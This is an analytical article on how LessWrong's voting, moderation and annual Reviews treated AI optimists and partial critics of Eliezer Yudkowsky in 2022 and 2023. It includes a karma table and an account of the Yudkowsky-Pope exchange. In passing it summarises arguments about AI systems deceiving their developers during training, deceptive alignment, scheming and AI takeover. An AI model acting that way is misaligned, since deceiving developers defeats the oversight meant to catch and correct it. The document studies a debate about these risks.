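# How LessWrong's votes, moderators and annual Reviews treated AI optimists in 2022 and 2023

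## The forum, the dispute and who counts as an optimist

LessWrong is a public forum for long essays and comments on human reasoning, artificial intelligence and the long-term future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009. It became the main place for debating his view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and for debating alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the weighted sum of those votes, called karma, affects what other readers see. Users who have collected more karma can cast heavier votes.

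In 2022 and 2023, several researchers argued on LessWrong that Yudkowsky was partly or entirely wrong. Some of them later said that the forum had not given dissent a fair hearing. Whether they were right depends on how voters, commenters and moderators treated their writing, and on how it ranked in the annual Review of older posts. It also depends, more than one might expect, on whose writing is counted.

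### Who runs the site

Yudkowsky has not run LessWrong for years. He turned to other work around 2013, and the forum declined. Oliver Habryka founded a team in 2017 to revive it, according to the team's 2021 announcement that it was taking the name Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone is a nonprofit that relies heavily on donations. LessWrong's FAQ describes this arrangement as protection against chasing clicks.

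Ruby (Ruben Bloom) described how LessWrong's staff divided their work in the spring of 2023. Ruby led the team and made the final decisions on policy and norms. Raemon (Raymond Arnold) decided which new users to admit and whom to warn or ban, and Robert Mushkatblat was in charge of the code. Habryka, long the chief moderator, had stepped back from the daily work by then, but as head of Lightcone he could overrule Ruby in an extreme case. Ruby added that LessWrong is not a democracy, and that the team cares most about the opinions of users who share the site's core values and contribute most to its goals. Many forums work that way, but it means much depends on how the staff interpret those values.

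Yudkowsky's standing comes mostly from his writing. The FAQ lists two of his works as part of the site's philosophical foundation, the Sequences (a long run of essays on rationality) and the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. According to LessWrong's staff page, he occasionally advises but no longer helps run the site, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he works, owns the domain name. On the same page, Mushkatblat credits one of Yudkowsky's 2022 posts with pushing him to do something about the risk from AI. More recently, Lightcone Infrastructure worked on the website and marketing for MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to its appeal for 2026 funds. The people who set the rules were therefore not neutral about the danger, which is a reason to look closely at what they did but doesn't show that they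 did anything wrong.

In 2018, the LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum, a second site for established alignment researchers. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) put its membership at 50 to 100 people, who could post directly and promote other people's work from LessWrong. Anyone else's submission went to a review queue, with a decision promised within three days. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, but the two sites keep separate karma, so one essay can have two scores from different groups of voters.

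### What Yudkowsky claimed in 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was sincere. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should work to improve the odds of survival a little without expecting to survive. He gave his reasons in June 2022 in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what human minds can do. He argued that engineers normally learn from failure, but nobody would be left to learn from the first serious failure of a system able to kill everyone. Developers must therefore train systems that are still too weak to be dangerous, then rely on good behaviour carrying over to far more capable ones. Yudkowsky expected that it would not carry over, partly because some problems,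 such as an AI behaving well to deceive its programmers, may first appear when systems are already dangerous. It would not help for one cautious developer to hold back, because others would reach the same capability within a couple of years. He did not think the problem was unsolvable in principle, given a century and unlimited retries. He would have settled for a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people.

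### Eight dissenters

These are the writers whose treatment matters most here, with the post that best states each one's disagreement.

- Paul Christiano formerly led language-model alignment at OpenAI. On 19 June 2022 Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argued that researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from experiments before the first critical try, and that AI will improve itself gradually.
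- Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, published "Reward is not the optimization target" in July 2022. Its claim is that rewards in training reshape how a system thinks, and that the system does not thereby come to want reward.
- Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a project known for its surveys of machine learning researchers. Her "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", of October 2022, went through the standard argument for catastrophe and pointed out gaps in it, for example the step from slightly wrong goals to disastrous ones.
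- Quintin Pope answered a podcast interview with Yudkowsky in March 2023. Pope's *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) argues that human values form by fairly simple learning, much like the learning in current AI, and that human evolution tells us almost nothing about how hard alignment is.
- Jacob Cannell, in "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" of April 2023, held that the brain is already close to physical limits of efficiency, which leaves little room for a sudden leap to godlike AI.
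- 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer, went back in June 2023 to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about the speed of AI progress, and judged that Hanson's predictions had held up somewhat better.
- Matthew Barnett argued in October 2023 that GPT-4's grasp of ordinary human values counts against older MIRI arguments about how hard it would be to convey those values to a machine.
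- Nora Belrose, a researcher in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), wrote "AI is easy to control" with Pope in late 2023. They argued that developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network, which no parent or teacher can do with a child's brain.

Belrose and Pope published their essay on their new website, AI Optimism, and LessWrong users found it partly through a critical reply. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) praised the two for making substantive arguments, most of which he disagreed with.

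### Partial critics and optimists

All eight disagreed with Yudkowsky, but not all of them thought the danger was small. For the purposes of the complaint, an optimist thinks alignment is probably tractable and puts the chance of extinction from AI at about 5% or less. A partial critic rejects important parts of Yudkowsky's argument but still considers the risk serious.

Christiano is a partial critic. His post opens with 19 points of agreement, the first being that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". Fortune (2023) reported that in the spring of 2023 he spoke of something approaching "a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. That April he gave separate estimates of 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most people dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in any way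 in that period. He warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit, but even allowing for that imprecision, none of them is an optimist's estimate. Grace's guess of 10 to 20% for extinction in the coming decades makes her a partial critic too.

Turner's post is the easiest to misclassify. It disputes an assumption behind many frightening scenarios in which a trained AI schemes to seize control of its own reward signal. An AI that does not want reward may still want something else that is bad for people, so the post leaves the overall level of risk open. A month earlier, Christiano had included nearly the same point in his list of agreements with Yudkowsky, writing that training on a reward function does not generally produce a system motivated to maximize reward. Turner did say in 2022 that alignment had come to look easier to him. His shard theory, developed with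 Pope, is an account of how rewards shape many separate values in a learner, each active in its own contexts, and it became one basis of the optimists' case. But a vote for "Reward is not the optimization target" endorsed only a technical correction. 1a3orn's check of old predictions is similarly narrow. A month later 1a3orn wrote about ways in which AI regulation could increase the risk of extinction, which suggests that 1a3orn did not consider the risk negligible and fits better among the partial critics.

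On the other side, Pope estimated the chance of doom at around 5%, and he and Belrose later put extinction at about 1%, which they called a tail risk. Pessimists often point out that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans want ice cream and use contraception. Pope replies that evolution could only set up the brain's learning process and reward circuits and could not directly control what people came to value, whereas AI training adjusts the network that does the thinking, using data full of human values. If he is right, a central pessimist analogy fails. Christiano does not go quite so far in his post, where he calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" and proposes animal breeding as a better one. Cannell also counts as an optimist, though more because of the direction of his argument than because of a numerical estimate.

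Whether Barnett counts as an optimist depends on what "doom" means. He is an optimist about the sudden catastrophe Yudkowsky described and a partial critic about a slower one. Greg Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, asked people with low estimates how they expected things to go well. Barnett answered that his probability was in the single digits if "doom" meant a sudden takeover after which AI quickly kills everyone. His probability of human extinction or disempowerment from any cause was higher, especially over very long periods. Weeks before, he had sketched a future he called "somewhat likely", in which AIs take over nearly all work and power with human consent, their values drift, and people end up disempowered or extinct.

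Someone can also meet one half of the definition without the other, by thinking alignment is tractable but still expecting a bad outcome. Byrnes granted, for the sake of argument, that an easy technical solution to alignment exists, and he still expected a takeover because some people would fail to use it. The 5% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary too, since raising it to 20% would make Grace an optimist. In early 2023 the median machine learning researcher in Grace's survey gave something like a 5 to 10% chance of a very bad outcome, the average person working on alignment perhaps 30%, and Yudkowsky apparently more than 90%. The optimists were therefore unusual on LessWrong, but their views were not far from ordinary opinion in the wider field.

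Whether LessWrong rewarded dissent depends on who counts as an optimist. If Christiano, Grace and Turner count, it clearly did, since Christiano's post received one of the highest scores of its year. Vanessa Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) supports counting them, because it treats Christiano and Yudkowsky as representatives of two opposed camps within AI safety. But both camps take the danger seriously, and a forum can welcome arguments between them while being cold to people who think both are mistaken. Without the partial critics, the evidence shrinks to a few posts by Pope, Belrose, Cannell and, on one definition, Barnett, with much more uneven scores. The listed posts from 2022 all come from partial critics, and the optimists' posts all date from 2023, after ChatGPT had brought many newcomers to the subject, so part of any gap between the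 groups may be due to the difference in year.

### What would show unfair treatment

An optimist has a real grievance if their post scored lower than a post of similar quality and novelty by a similarly well-known pessimist. A low score alone is much weaker evidence of unfair treatment, because quality, novelty and the author's fame each affect karma on their own.

Fame is the most obvious reason that votes on different posts are hard to compare. Yudkowsky founded the forum, and the Alignment Forum's FAQ recommended a series by Christiano to newcomers as one of four introductions to the field, so both men already had an audience. Christiano labelled his disagreements "mostly stated without argument", and Yudkowsky described his own list, "AGI Ruin", as a poorly organized set of rants. An unknown author would have had trouble winning hundreds of votes for either. The two lists can reasonably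 be compared with each other, but comparing "AGI Ruin" with a post by Pope or Cannell mostly measures who is better known. Byrnes's reply to Belrose and Pope is a fairer comparison for Pope's own post, because both are long technical rebuttals by working alignment researchers who didn't found the site.

Novelty also affects votes, since a prominent researcher's announcement that survival is out of reach is bigger news than the fifth careful reply to him. Tone matters too. Cannell opened his post by warning readers not to mistake Yudkowsky's writing talent for technical knowledge, and a voter could downvote the post for that without disagreeing with its physics.

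Quality is the hardest condition to hold equal, because readers judge an argument partly by its conclusion. Byrnes, who was courteous throughout, wrote that he did not think anyone could consider the subject "carefully and fairly" and arrive at a 1% chance of AI takeover. A reader who believes that will, in good faith, see a 1% estimate as a sign of careless work. LessWrong lets readers record agreement separately from karma on comments but not on posts, so a post's score combines readers' views of how well it is argued with their views of whether it is right. Hindsight has not provided a neutral measure of quality either. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one commenter put Christiano only slightly ahead of Yudkowsky on predictions.

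High scores need the same caution, because a famous optimist's post might score well but still lower than it would have with a gloomier conclusion. With four optimists and a handful of posts, a single popular essay can reverse a comparison of averages, so matched pairs and the reasons readers gave at the time are better evidence than any overall figure. Even a perfect comparison would leave out rebuttals that people wrote but never posted because they expected a bad reception.

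## What the karma scores of optimist posts and comments show

### How a vote becomes a score

LessWrong readers can upvote or downvote a post or comment, and holding the button a little longer makes the vote a strong one. How much a strong vote counts depends on the voter's own karma. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users reach a strong vote of about 6 points fairly quickly, most long-term users have 8 or 9, and a few have as many as 14. Each extra point takes roughly twice as much karma as the one before, so someone with a 14-point vote has a couple of hundred times as much karma as someone with a 6-point vote, but their strong vote counts only a little more than twice as much.

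Suppose a newcomer writes a comment arguing that AI is unlikely to kill anyone. The site automatically adds the newcomer's own upvote, and eight readers add ordinary upvotes. If each vote is worth one point, the comment's score is 9. Two long-term users then cast strong downvotes worth 8 and 9 points, and the score falls to −8. The next visitor sees a negative score, even though eight of the ten readers who voted liked the comment. A single user with a 14-point vote could have lowered the score from 9 to −5. If the two strong votes had been upvotes, the score would have risen to 26.

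Two such votes barely change the score of a post with 300 points, but they can determine a comment's score because most comments get no votes, as Raemon noted in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023). One user objected there that holding a button slightly longer should not make an opinion count six times as much.

Users whose past writing earned more upvotes can cast heavier votes. If the readers who upvoted them leaned towards pessimism, the weighting would preserve some of that lean. But pessimists are not the only users with heavy votes, since Christiano and Turner have earned plenty of karma with their dissent.

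Scores also affect what people read. Karma moves a new post up the front page while age moves it down, so the first hours matter most. Under *The title is reasonable*, a post with 126 comments, the site put the top-scoring comments first and cut some short until a reader expanded them. An early strong downvote can therefore keep a comment from being seen by readers who might have upvoted it. Enough downvotes can also trigger automatic limits on how often a user may write.

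In 2022 LessWrong added a second vote, for agreement, to all new comment threads. Readers can now use karma to rate whether a comment is worth having and the agreement vote to show whether they think it is right. For instance, a comment by Raemon under *The title is reasonable* had a karma score of 46 and an agreement score of 36. The agreement score does not affect karma or the automatic limits. Strong votes count for more in the agreement score, as they do in karma, so it does not show how many readers agreed.

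Voters don't always keep karma and agreement separate. The user bhauth, whom the automatic system had limited, complained to Raemon that true but unfamiliar claims attract disagreement votes, and that other readers see the negative number and downvote the comment too. Some voters use both votes at once to reject a view. Pope, himself an optimist, once gave a comment both a strong downvote and a strong disagreement vote. He explained that he did so because its proposed standard of legal liability was "genuinely insane", as it would have held organizations liable for any action they had not proved safe.

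### Twenty posts compared

Posts still have only the karma vote. The counts below come from LessWrong's topic listings and archive, chiefly *AI Risk Skepticism* and *AI Risk*. Scores change as readers vote, so each row gives the date of the count or the narrowest date range available. Three less prominent dissenters, DavidW, titotal and Noosphere89, appear as optimists, as Cannell does, because of the direction of their arguments, whether or not they gave a probability below 5%.

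| Posted | Author and post | View | Karma | Comments | Minutes to read | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2022 | Yudkowsky, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" | pessimist | 339 | 545 | 18 | Oct 2024 to Oct 2025 |
| Jun 2022 | Yudkowsky, "AGI Ruin" | pessimist | 955 | 711 | 30 | Oct 2025 |
| Jun 2022 | Christiano, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | partial critic | 907 | 224 | 18 | Oct 2025 |
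| Jul 2022 | Soares, "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge" | pessimist | 315 | 89 | 29 | Oct 2025 |
| Jul 2022 | Turner, "Reward is not the optimization target" | partial critic | 375 | 123 | 10 | by Mar 2025 |
| Aug 2022 | Pope, "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI" | optimist | 82 | 18 | 8 | Jan 2026 |
| Oct 2022 | Soares, "Contra shard theory" | pessimist | 105 | 19 | 2 | by Mar 2025 |
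| Oct 2022 | Grace, "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" | partial critic | 375 | 125 | 34 | Jan 2026 |
| Dec 2022 | Turner, "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems" | partial critic | 148 | 22 | 47 | by Mar 2025 |
| Feb 2023 | DavidW, "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" | optimist | 89 | 31 | 14 | Jan 2026 |
| Feb 2023 | Miotti and Alfour, "AGI in sight" | pessimist | 228 | 135 | 6 | Oct 2025 |
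| Mar 2023 | Pope, "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" | optimist | 363 | 233 | 39 | Jan 2026 |
| Apr 2023 | Soares, "If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous" | pessimist | 200 | 11 | 2 | by Dec 2024 |
| Apr 2023 | 1a3orn, "Giant (In)scrutable Matrices" | partial critic | 196 | 37 | 5 | by Dec 2024 |
| Apr 2023 | Pope, "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" | optimist | 214 | 65 | 15 | Jan 2026 |
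| Apr 2023 | Cannell, "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" | optimist | 91 | 111 | 9 | Jan 2026 |
| May 2023 | Bensinger, "An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin" | pessimist | 91 | 26 | 19 | Oct 2025 |
| May 2023 | titotal, "The bullseye framework: My case against AI doom" | optimist | 90 | 35 | 17 | Jan 2026 |
| Oct 2023 | Noosphere89, "Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment" | optimist | 28 | 129 | 25 | Jan 2026 |
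| Oct 2023 | Roko, "Architects of Our Own Demise" | pessimist | 175 | 75 | 3 | Oct 2024 to Oct 2025 |

Partial critics did well. Christiano's list got about 5% less karma than the one it answered, and the two are as close to a matched pair as the forum offers. Turner's July post outscored Soares's post from the same month. Grace's October post got more than three times as much karma as Soares's, but they are hard to compare because his was a two-minute reply to a technical theory and hers was a long survey of the whole argument.

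Two posts from April 2023 make a better comparison. On 3 April, Soares, who led MIRI, warned that successful interpretability research could help make AI more capable before anyone could make it safe. A day later, 1a3orn responded to Yudkowsky's complaint that AI consists of giant inscrutable matrices by suggesting that they might be the best option available. Both posts are short and concern what researchers can learn by looking inside a network. Soares's post reached 200 karma and 1a3orn's reached 196. Soares's greater standing should have given him an advantage, so a nearly equal score is a good result for the less pessimistic post.

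The optimists' scores are harder to interpret. The fairest comparison is from May 2023, when titotal's case against doom scored 90 and Rob Bensinger's argument for expecting ruin scored 91. The posts are about equally long, and Bensinger worked for MIRI, so if reputation helped either post, it was probably his. Optimists did much worse in two other months. In February 2023, DavidW scored 89 while Andrea Miotti and Gabriel Alfour scored 228, and in October, Noosphere89 scored 28 while Roko scored 175. But DavidW's post dealt with one technical failure, an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals, while Miotti and Alfour wrote a six-minute overview of the race to AGI. Noosphere89 later withdrew support for the essay as it stood and changed its title to promise a new version, which is at least weak evidence that quality contributed to the low score.

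The median score in the table is 375 for partial critics, 214 for pessimists and 90 for optimists. Leaving out 2022 barely narrows the gap, since the pessimists' median for 2023 alone is just under 190. However, most of these pessimists were already well known on the forum, and several of the optimists were not. Pope, an alignment researcher who did have an established following, is the only optimist in the table who scored above 91.

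Pope's March 2023 essay got 363 points, more than any pessimist post of 2023 in the table, even though it was long and technical and attacked the forum's founder by name. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%, so the score can't be attributed to agreement between two camps that both expect serious danger. LessWrong's *AI Risk*, with karma counted some time after late October 2024, lists the post that linked to the Yudkowsky interview Pope was replying to at only 83 points, though link posts tend to get less karma than original essays.

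Pope's essay of the following month, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), gained karma more slowly. It challenged the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead and leave alignment behind, as human abilities once outran biological evolution. He argued that humans leapt ahead because culture let each generation keep some of what earlier ones had learned. Before that, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. AI developers have no comparable loss to eliminate, so in Pope's view the human case gives no reason to expect the same kind of jump. An undated archived copy shows the essay at 149 points on LessWrong and 44 on the Alignment Forum. Its LessWrong score was 201 by January 2025 and 214 a year later, so the archived figure is almost a third too low.

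Cannell's score, by contrast, fell. LessWrong's *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism*, an earlier version of the sceptics' listing, gave his post 109 points, and by January 2026 it had 91. The number of comments stayed at 111, so the score fell after the discussion had ended. A few strong downvotes could explain the drop. Nothing suggests that readers turned against optimists in general during that time, and Pope's two essays of spring 2023 both gained points between the same two counts.

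Barnett's "Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies" (January 2024) drew 41 comments and scored 63, closer to Cannell's level than to Pope's. He criticized analogies that make AI seem harmless as well as those that make it seem dangerous, so the score is weak evidence of how voters treated optimism.

### Does the forum reward good dissent?

Raemon addressed users who believed that they were losing karma for disagreeing with the forum. He thought this happened occasionally but was usually not the explanation. He sorted posts and comments by quality and by whether they supported the local consensus:

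| | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | usually somewhat upvoted; heavily if funny or emotionally resonant | usually well upvoted |
| Contrarian | usually somewhat downvoted; heavily if rude | usually heavily upvoted |

He added that contrarian posts of middling quality tend to get modest upvotes. He cited Christiano's list and Holden Karnofsky's older critique of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) as examples of rewarded dissent. Karnofsky's critique was for a long time the most upvoted post on the site. He thought people who complained about downvotes had mostly argued badly or repeated old points without addressing the standard replies.

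The table supports the claim that good contrarian writing gets upvoted. Christiano, Grace, Turner and Pope all got heavy upvotes for posts that many readers considered wrong in important respects. But this reasoning is circular if high karma is also the proof that a post is good. For Pope's April essay, there is evidence of quality from outside LessWrong's voters, because Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation, awarded it a prize. For the posts around 90 points, the scores alone don't show whether the work was middling or readers undervalued good work.

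No optimist post in the table scores below zero, and the two lowest-scoring posts from 2022 and 2023 in LessWrong's *AI Risk Skepticism* listing have 5 karma each. But topic listings are a poor place to look for low-scoring dissent, because users add posts to them by hand and few people bother to add one that did badly.

A complete run of fifty posts in LessWrong's archive, from 2 to 4 April 2023, avoids that problem. Half of them had scores of 9 or less when counted, and ten were negative. Cannell's 91 is high by that standard, and 1a3orn's 196 was the third-highest score of the fifty. The lowest scores included −19 for a post recasting AI's risks in terms of "more predictable outcomes" and −18 for one that found hope in the idea of a suicidal AGI. A question from someone just starting to grasp shard theory, the optimists' favoured account of how values form, scored −20 and drew one comment.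 But sympathy for the other side evidently did not guarantee a low score, since a request for the best version of the sceptical case made by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, got 26.

Accepting the danger also protected weak posts less reliably than Raemon's grid suggests. "Superintelligence will outsmart us or it isn't superintelligence" stood at −4 and "Strategies to Prevent AI Annihilation" at −2. Both scores are higher than −19, which is consistent with the grid, but two strong votes can make a 15-point difference.

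Even if Raemon's grid describes the voting correctly, the critics are partly right, because two equally weak posts can end up on opposite sides of zero when one agrees with the forum and the other doesn't. Raemon accepted that it was reasonable to ask whether this was fair, but said he basically trusted the karma system to separate writing the site should have less of from writing that was at least plausibly good. The difference hardly matters for an expert like Pope. It matters much more for a newcomer whose first attempt is mediocre, since a pessimist gets mild encouragement and an optimist gets a negative score. The demand for new arguments adds to the difference if voters enforce it mainly against people who disagree with them.

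### Belrose's "wall of downvotes"

A handful of voters can do the most damage in comments, and the best-known complaint about comment voting concerns Nora Belrose. In April 2024 a user protesting the moderators' limits on posting called Belrose one of the site's best contributors on what AI can do, linked to Belrose's comment history, and told readers to look at the "wall of downvotes". The user gave average karma per comment for several other users, including one at 2.23 and another at 2.52, but gave no average, total or count of negative comments for Belrose.

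Without those figures, the phrase is an impression from someone with a grievance, though it may be accurate for some threads. Agreement scores can also create that impression, since a comment with positive karma and strongly negative agreement looks unpopular at a glance even though readers voted that it was worth posting. Checking whether her comments received low karma or only low agreement would require their karma scores, preferably beside those of pessimists' comments in the same threads.

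Belrose's posts do not appear to have been heavily downvoted. "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", which she wrote with Pope in February 2024, had 111 points and 200 comments by January 2026, up from 99 points at the earlier count. It disputes the argument that developers should expect training to produce a schemer because most of the minds it could produce would be schemers. Her link to a video criticizing a classic argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had 16 points. Neither score is especially high, and 200 comments on a post with 111 points suggests a hard-fought argument. But a post can score well while its author has a bad experience in the replies, so these figures do not refute the complaint about comments.

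Opposing the optimists did not guarantee approval either. Days after Belrose and Pope published "AI is easy to control", Soares (2023) briefly dismissed it in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. Another critical post, "The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)", followed on 3 December 2023. It stood at −7 on LessWrong and 3 on the related Effective Altruism Forum. One long-term user's strong downvote could account for most of the −7, so neither this post nor a single unpopular comment by an optimist is enough to support a general conclusion.

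### Fame, length, topic and readership

Obscure pessimists also had trouble getting noticed. On 22 March 2023, the day after Pope published his objections to Yudkowsky, Simon Möller posted "Why AI Safety is Hard". LessWrong listed it at 3 points with no comments. Earlier that month Liron Shapira, a committed pessimist, had published "Contra Hanson on AI Risk", an eight-minute reply to Robin Hanson. It got 36 points, while Cannell's nine-minute "Contra Yudkowsky" got 91. If voters had cared only about an author's side, Shapira's post should have scored higher than Cannell's.

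Part of Cannell's advantage probably came from having Yudkowsky's name in his title. The most popular posts of June 2022 were Yudkowsky's list, "AGI Ruin", and Christiano's answer to it, and a collection of the DeepMind alignment team's opinions on the same list reached 395 points that August. Disagreeing with Yudkowsky gave an author access to the audience he already had. Posting early also helped, but not always. A user called mukashi posted "Why I don't believe in doom" two days after "AGI Ruin" and got 6 points and 30 comments.

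Length alone explains little about karma. Soares's two-minute post got 200 points, and Turner's 47-minute post got 148. Pope's longest essay was his most popular, but the long posts by Grace and Yudkowsky were also their most popular. A long essay may show voters that the author did some work, but it also loses readers before the end, and some of those who stay will vote based on the introduction.

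A post's comment count doesn't show whether readers approved of it. The optimists Cannell and Noosphere89 both drew more comments than points, but so did Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity", with 545 comments to 339 points. Soares's post on interpretability had only 11 comments for its 200 points, perhaps because it gave readers less to argue about. Whatever a post's score, a large number of comments can be hard on an author who tries to answer them all.

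Growth in readership is the hardest influence on karma to remove. Pope argued in August 2022 that evolution is a bad analogy for AI, in a post that has 82 karma. His April 2023 essay, which has 214, repeated that argument in one section and added an argument about sudden leaps in ability. Between the two, ChatGPT had brought many newcomers to the forum, and the March essay had made Pope better known. The second essay was also longer and broader, so nobody can tell how much of the extra karma came from a bigger audience. More people were writing too. The site published 6,264 posts in 2023, about 17 a day, all competing for the same front page.

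Between the earlier count and October 2025, "AGI Ruin" gained 47 points and Christiano's answer gained 19, which widened the gap between them from 20 points to 48. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, and its readers may have looked up Yudkowsky's original list. Some of the difference between the two scores therefore reflects the interests of people who arrived three years later rather than how the forum received Christiano's dissent in summer 2022.

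## How Yudkowsky and other users answered the optimists

Replies are a better guide than votes to how seriously people took the optimists, because a vote takes a second and a proper answer to a 39-minute essay can take days. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the two best-known pessimists, answered briefly. Several other users answered at length, and some conceded points.

### Yudkowsky's exchange with Pope

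Early in 2023 Yudkowsky told the hosts of the podcast Bankless that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Some listeners disagreed, but Quintin Pope noticed a complaint that optimists rarely engaged with the pessimists' specific arguments. He cited Robin Hanson's explanation that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own jargon, and outsiders who don't bother to learn it object only in general terms. Pope considered himself an insider, and in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, posted on 21 March, he went through the interview in order, quoting Yudkowsky's claims and explaining why he thought they were wrong.

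Yudkowsky's first comment began "This is kinda long." He asked Pope to name his strongest point, so that he could check whether one part of the essay held up. He also wondered why Pope had answered a simplified, off-the-cuff podcast when more detailed arguments existed.

Pope asked Yudkowsky to answer either of two parts of his argument, depending on how much time he had. Pope felt surest about whether current AI improves itself, writing that he was "pretty sure you're just wrong". He most wanted an answer to the part about evolution, which was much longer, and he marked where it began and ended.

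Yudkowsky answered the shorter objection. On the podcast he had contrasted today's AI with a system that "gets smarter as you run it", the way people improve over their lifetimes. Pope had objected that models do get smarter as developers train them, and that they also get better at learning from new data. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had "completely misunderstood" him. He said he had been talking about inference, the stage at which a finished model answers users, and that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time someone uses it.

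Pope said this reading had never occurred to him, because he thought of a person's lifelong learning and a single run of a trained model as completely different things. He thanked Yudkowsky, added the correction to his essay, and acknowledged that it fitted some of Yudkowsky's earlier writing. But he argued that the corrected claim was also wrong. He took Yudkowsky to be implying that AI could advance much more suddenly once models learned as they ran. Pope answered that developers could already build such models, and that keeping training separate from use was mostly a choice. DeepMind could have made its Go program AlphaGo Zero learn during games instead of only after them. OpenAI could have let GPT-4 learn during a conversation, although that would have cost more and let malicious users feed it bad data. Some researchers did build systems that learn continuously, but these were not massively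 more efficient, so Pope saw no reason to expect continuous learning to cause a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky did not answer the new argument in that thread. He was right about what he had meant, since the words "as you run it" support him and Pope accepted the correction. But the exchange was a poor test of the essay. Asking for the strongest point is a sensible way to sample a long text if an error there makes the rest less likely to be right. Pope had offered the point he was most confident about, not the one that mattered most to his optimism, and he had misunderstood one spoken sentence. Yudkowsky did not address his argument about evolution, which did not depend on that sentence.

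### Was the podcast a fair target?

Yudkowsky again objected to the choice of a podcast to respond to, and wrote that anyone who wanted to grapple with his ideas should consider picking one item from "AGI Ruin". Pope answered that he had done that in August 2022. His post "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI" had quoted item 16 of the list, where Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that training a system hard on one objective does not make it pursue that objective. Pope said that post had drawn less than 5% as many comments in seven months as his new post had in a day.

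By January 2026 the August post had 18 comments, about 8% of the March essay's 233, which is a slightly smaller gap than Pope reported. If his figure was accurate, at most 11 of those 18 comments existed when he wrote, and the rest came after he had drawn attention to the post. The karma gap was much smaller, so readers apparently thought better of the August post than its few comments would suggest.

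A moderator told Pope that people enjoy discussing the flaws in popular, off-the-cuff talks, and that most comments come from quarrels that draw people in and from sharply divisive statements. The team had tried to reduce this but had only partly succeeded. The explanation is plausible, though Yudkowsky's name in the title of the March essay must also have attracted comments. Optimists still faced an awkward choice, because a reply to Yudkowsky's written case got little discussion, while a reply to his podcast got plenty but led him to complain that it was the wrong thing to answer.

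Readers disagreed about Yudkowsky's complaint. One user had assumed that Pope was just reacting to a podcast he had come across, and so could hardly have known about "AGI Ruin". Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, pointed out that Pope had been writing on the forum for more than two years and had commented on "AGI Ruin" itself. The user then found Yudkowsky's grumpiness much more reasonable. Another reader thought the podcast was a perfectly good target, since Yudkowsky had gone on it to influence the public. Pope was trying to influence the same public, so he did not need Yudkowsky's personal attention. On that view, Yudkowsky would have done better to say nothing than to complain about the length.

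### How readers judged Yudkowsky's reply

A user called iceman found Yudkowsky's reply "enraging", because people in alignment often complained that critics would not engage with their ideas, and this critic had. Another user, who had donated to MIRI and had mostly agreed with Yudkowsky for years, called the reply "insanely disappointing" and thought it ironic that Yudkowsky, of all people, should object to a long blog post. The reply led this user to slightly lower their estimate of the chance of doom, though one brusque comment is weak evidence about that. The reaction shows that Yudkowsky lost some trust on his own side.

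A third user thought that because Yudkowsky was asking governments for policies that could increase the risk of war, even nuclear war, he should be willing to answer people who had made a serious effort to show that the policies were unnecessary. Someone replied that not answering every careful critic is different from refusing to answer any of them, and that asking for a critic's strongest point and then responding to it is different from both.

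Yudkowsky's defenders also pointed to his long published conversations with Paul Christiano and two other alignment researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. One defender said that after those debates, Yudkowsky had little reason to expect another critic to change his mind. This is a fair point about how he should spend his time, but it is weaker evidence that he had already dealt with Pope's arguments. Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, so a debate between them need not have covered Pope's reasons for optimism. Another reader thought the conversations had not settled much, and complained that people had tried hard to engage with Yudkowsky but had often failed to find predictions on which they differed.

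Some of the anger was about manners. One user thought Yudkowsky should have asked his question in a private message and accused him of "publicly humiliating" Pope, but later withdrew the phrase as an exaggeration. Another user preferred asking in public because everyone could see that Pope had chosen the disputed point himself. If Yudkowsky had chosen it, readers might have suspected him of looking for an easy target. Someone else suggested using a prediction market to decide whether the essay deserved Yudkowsky's time, and a user linked to one.

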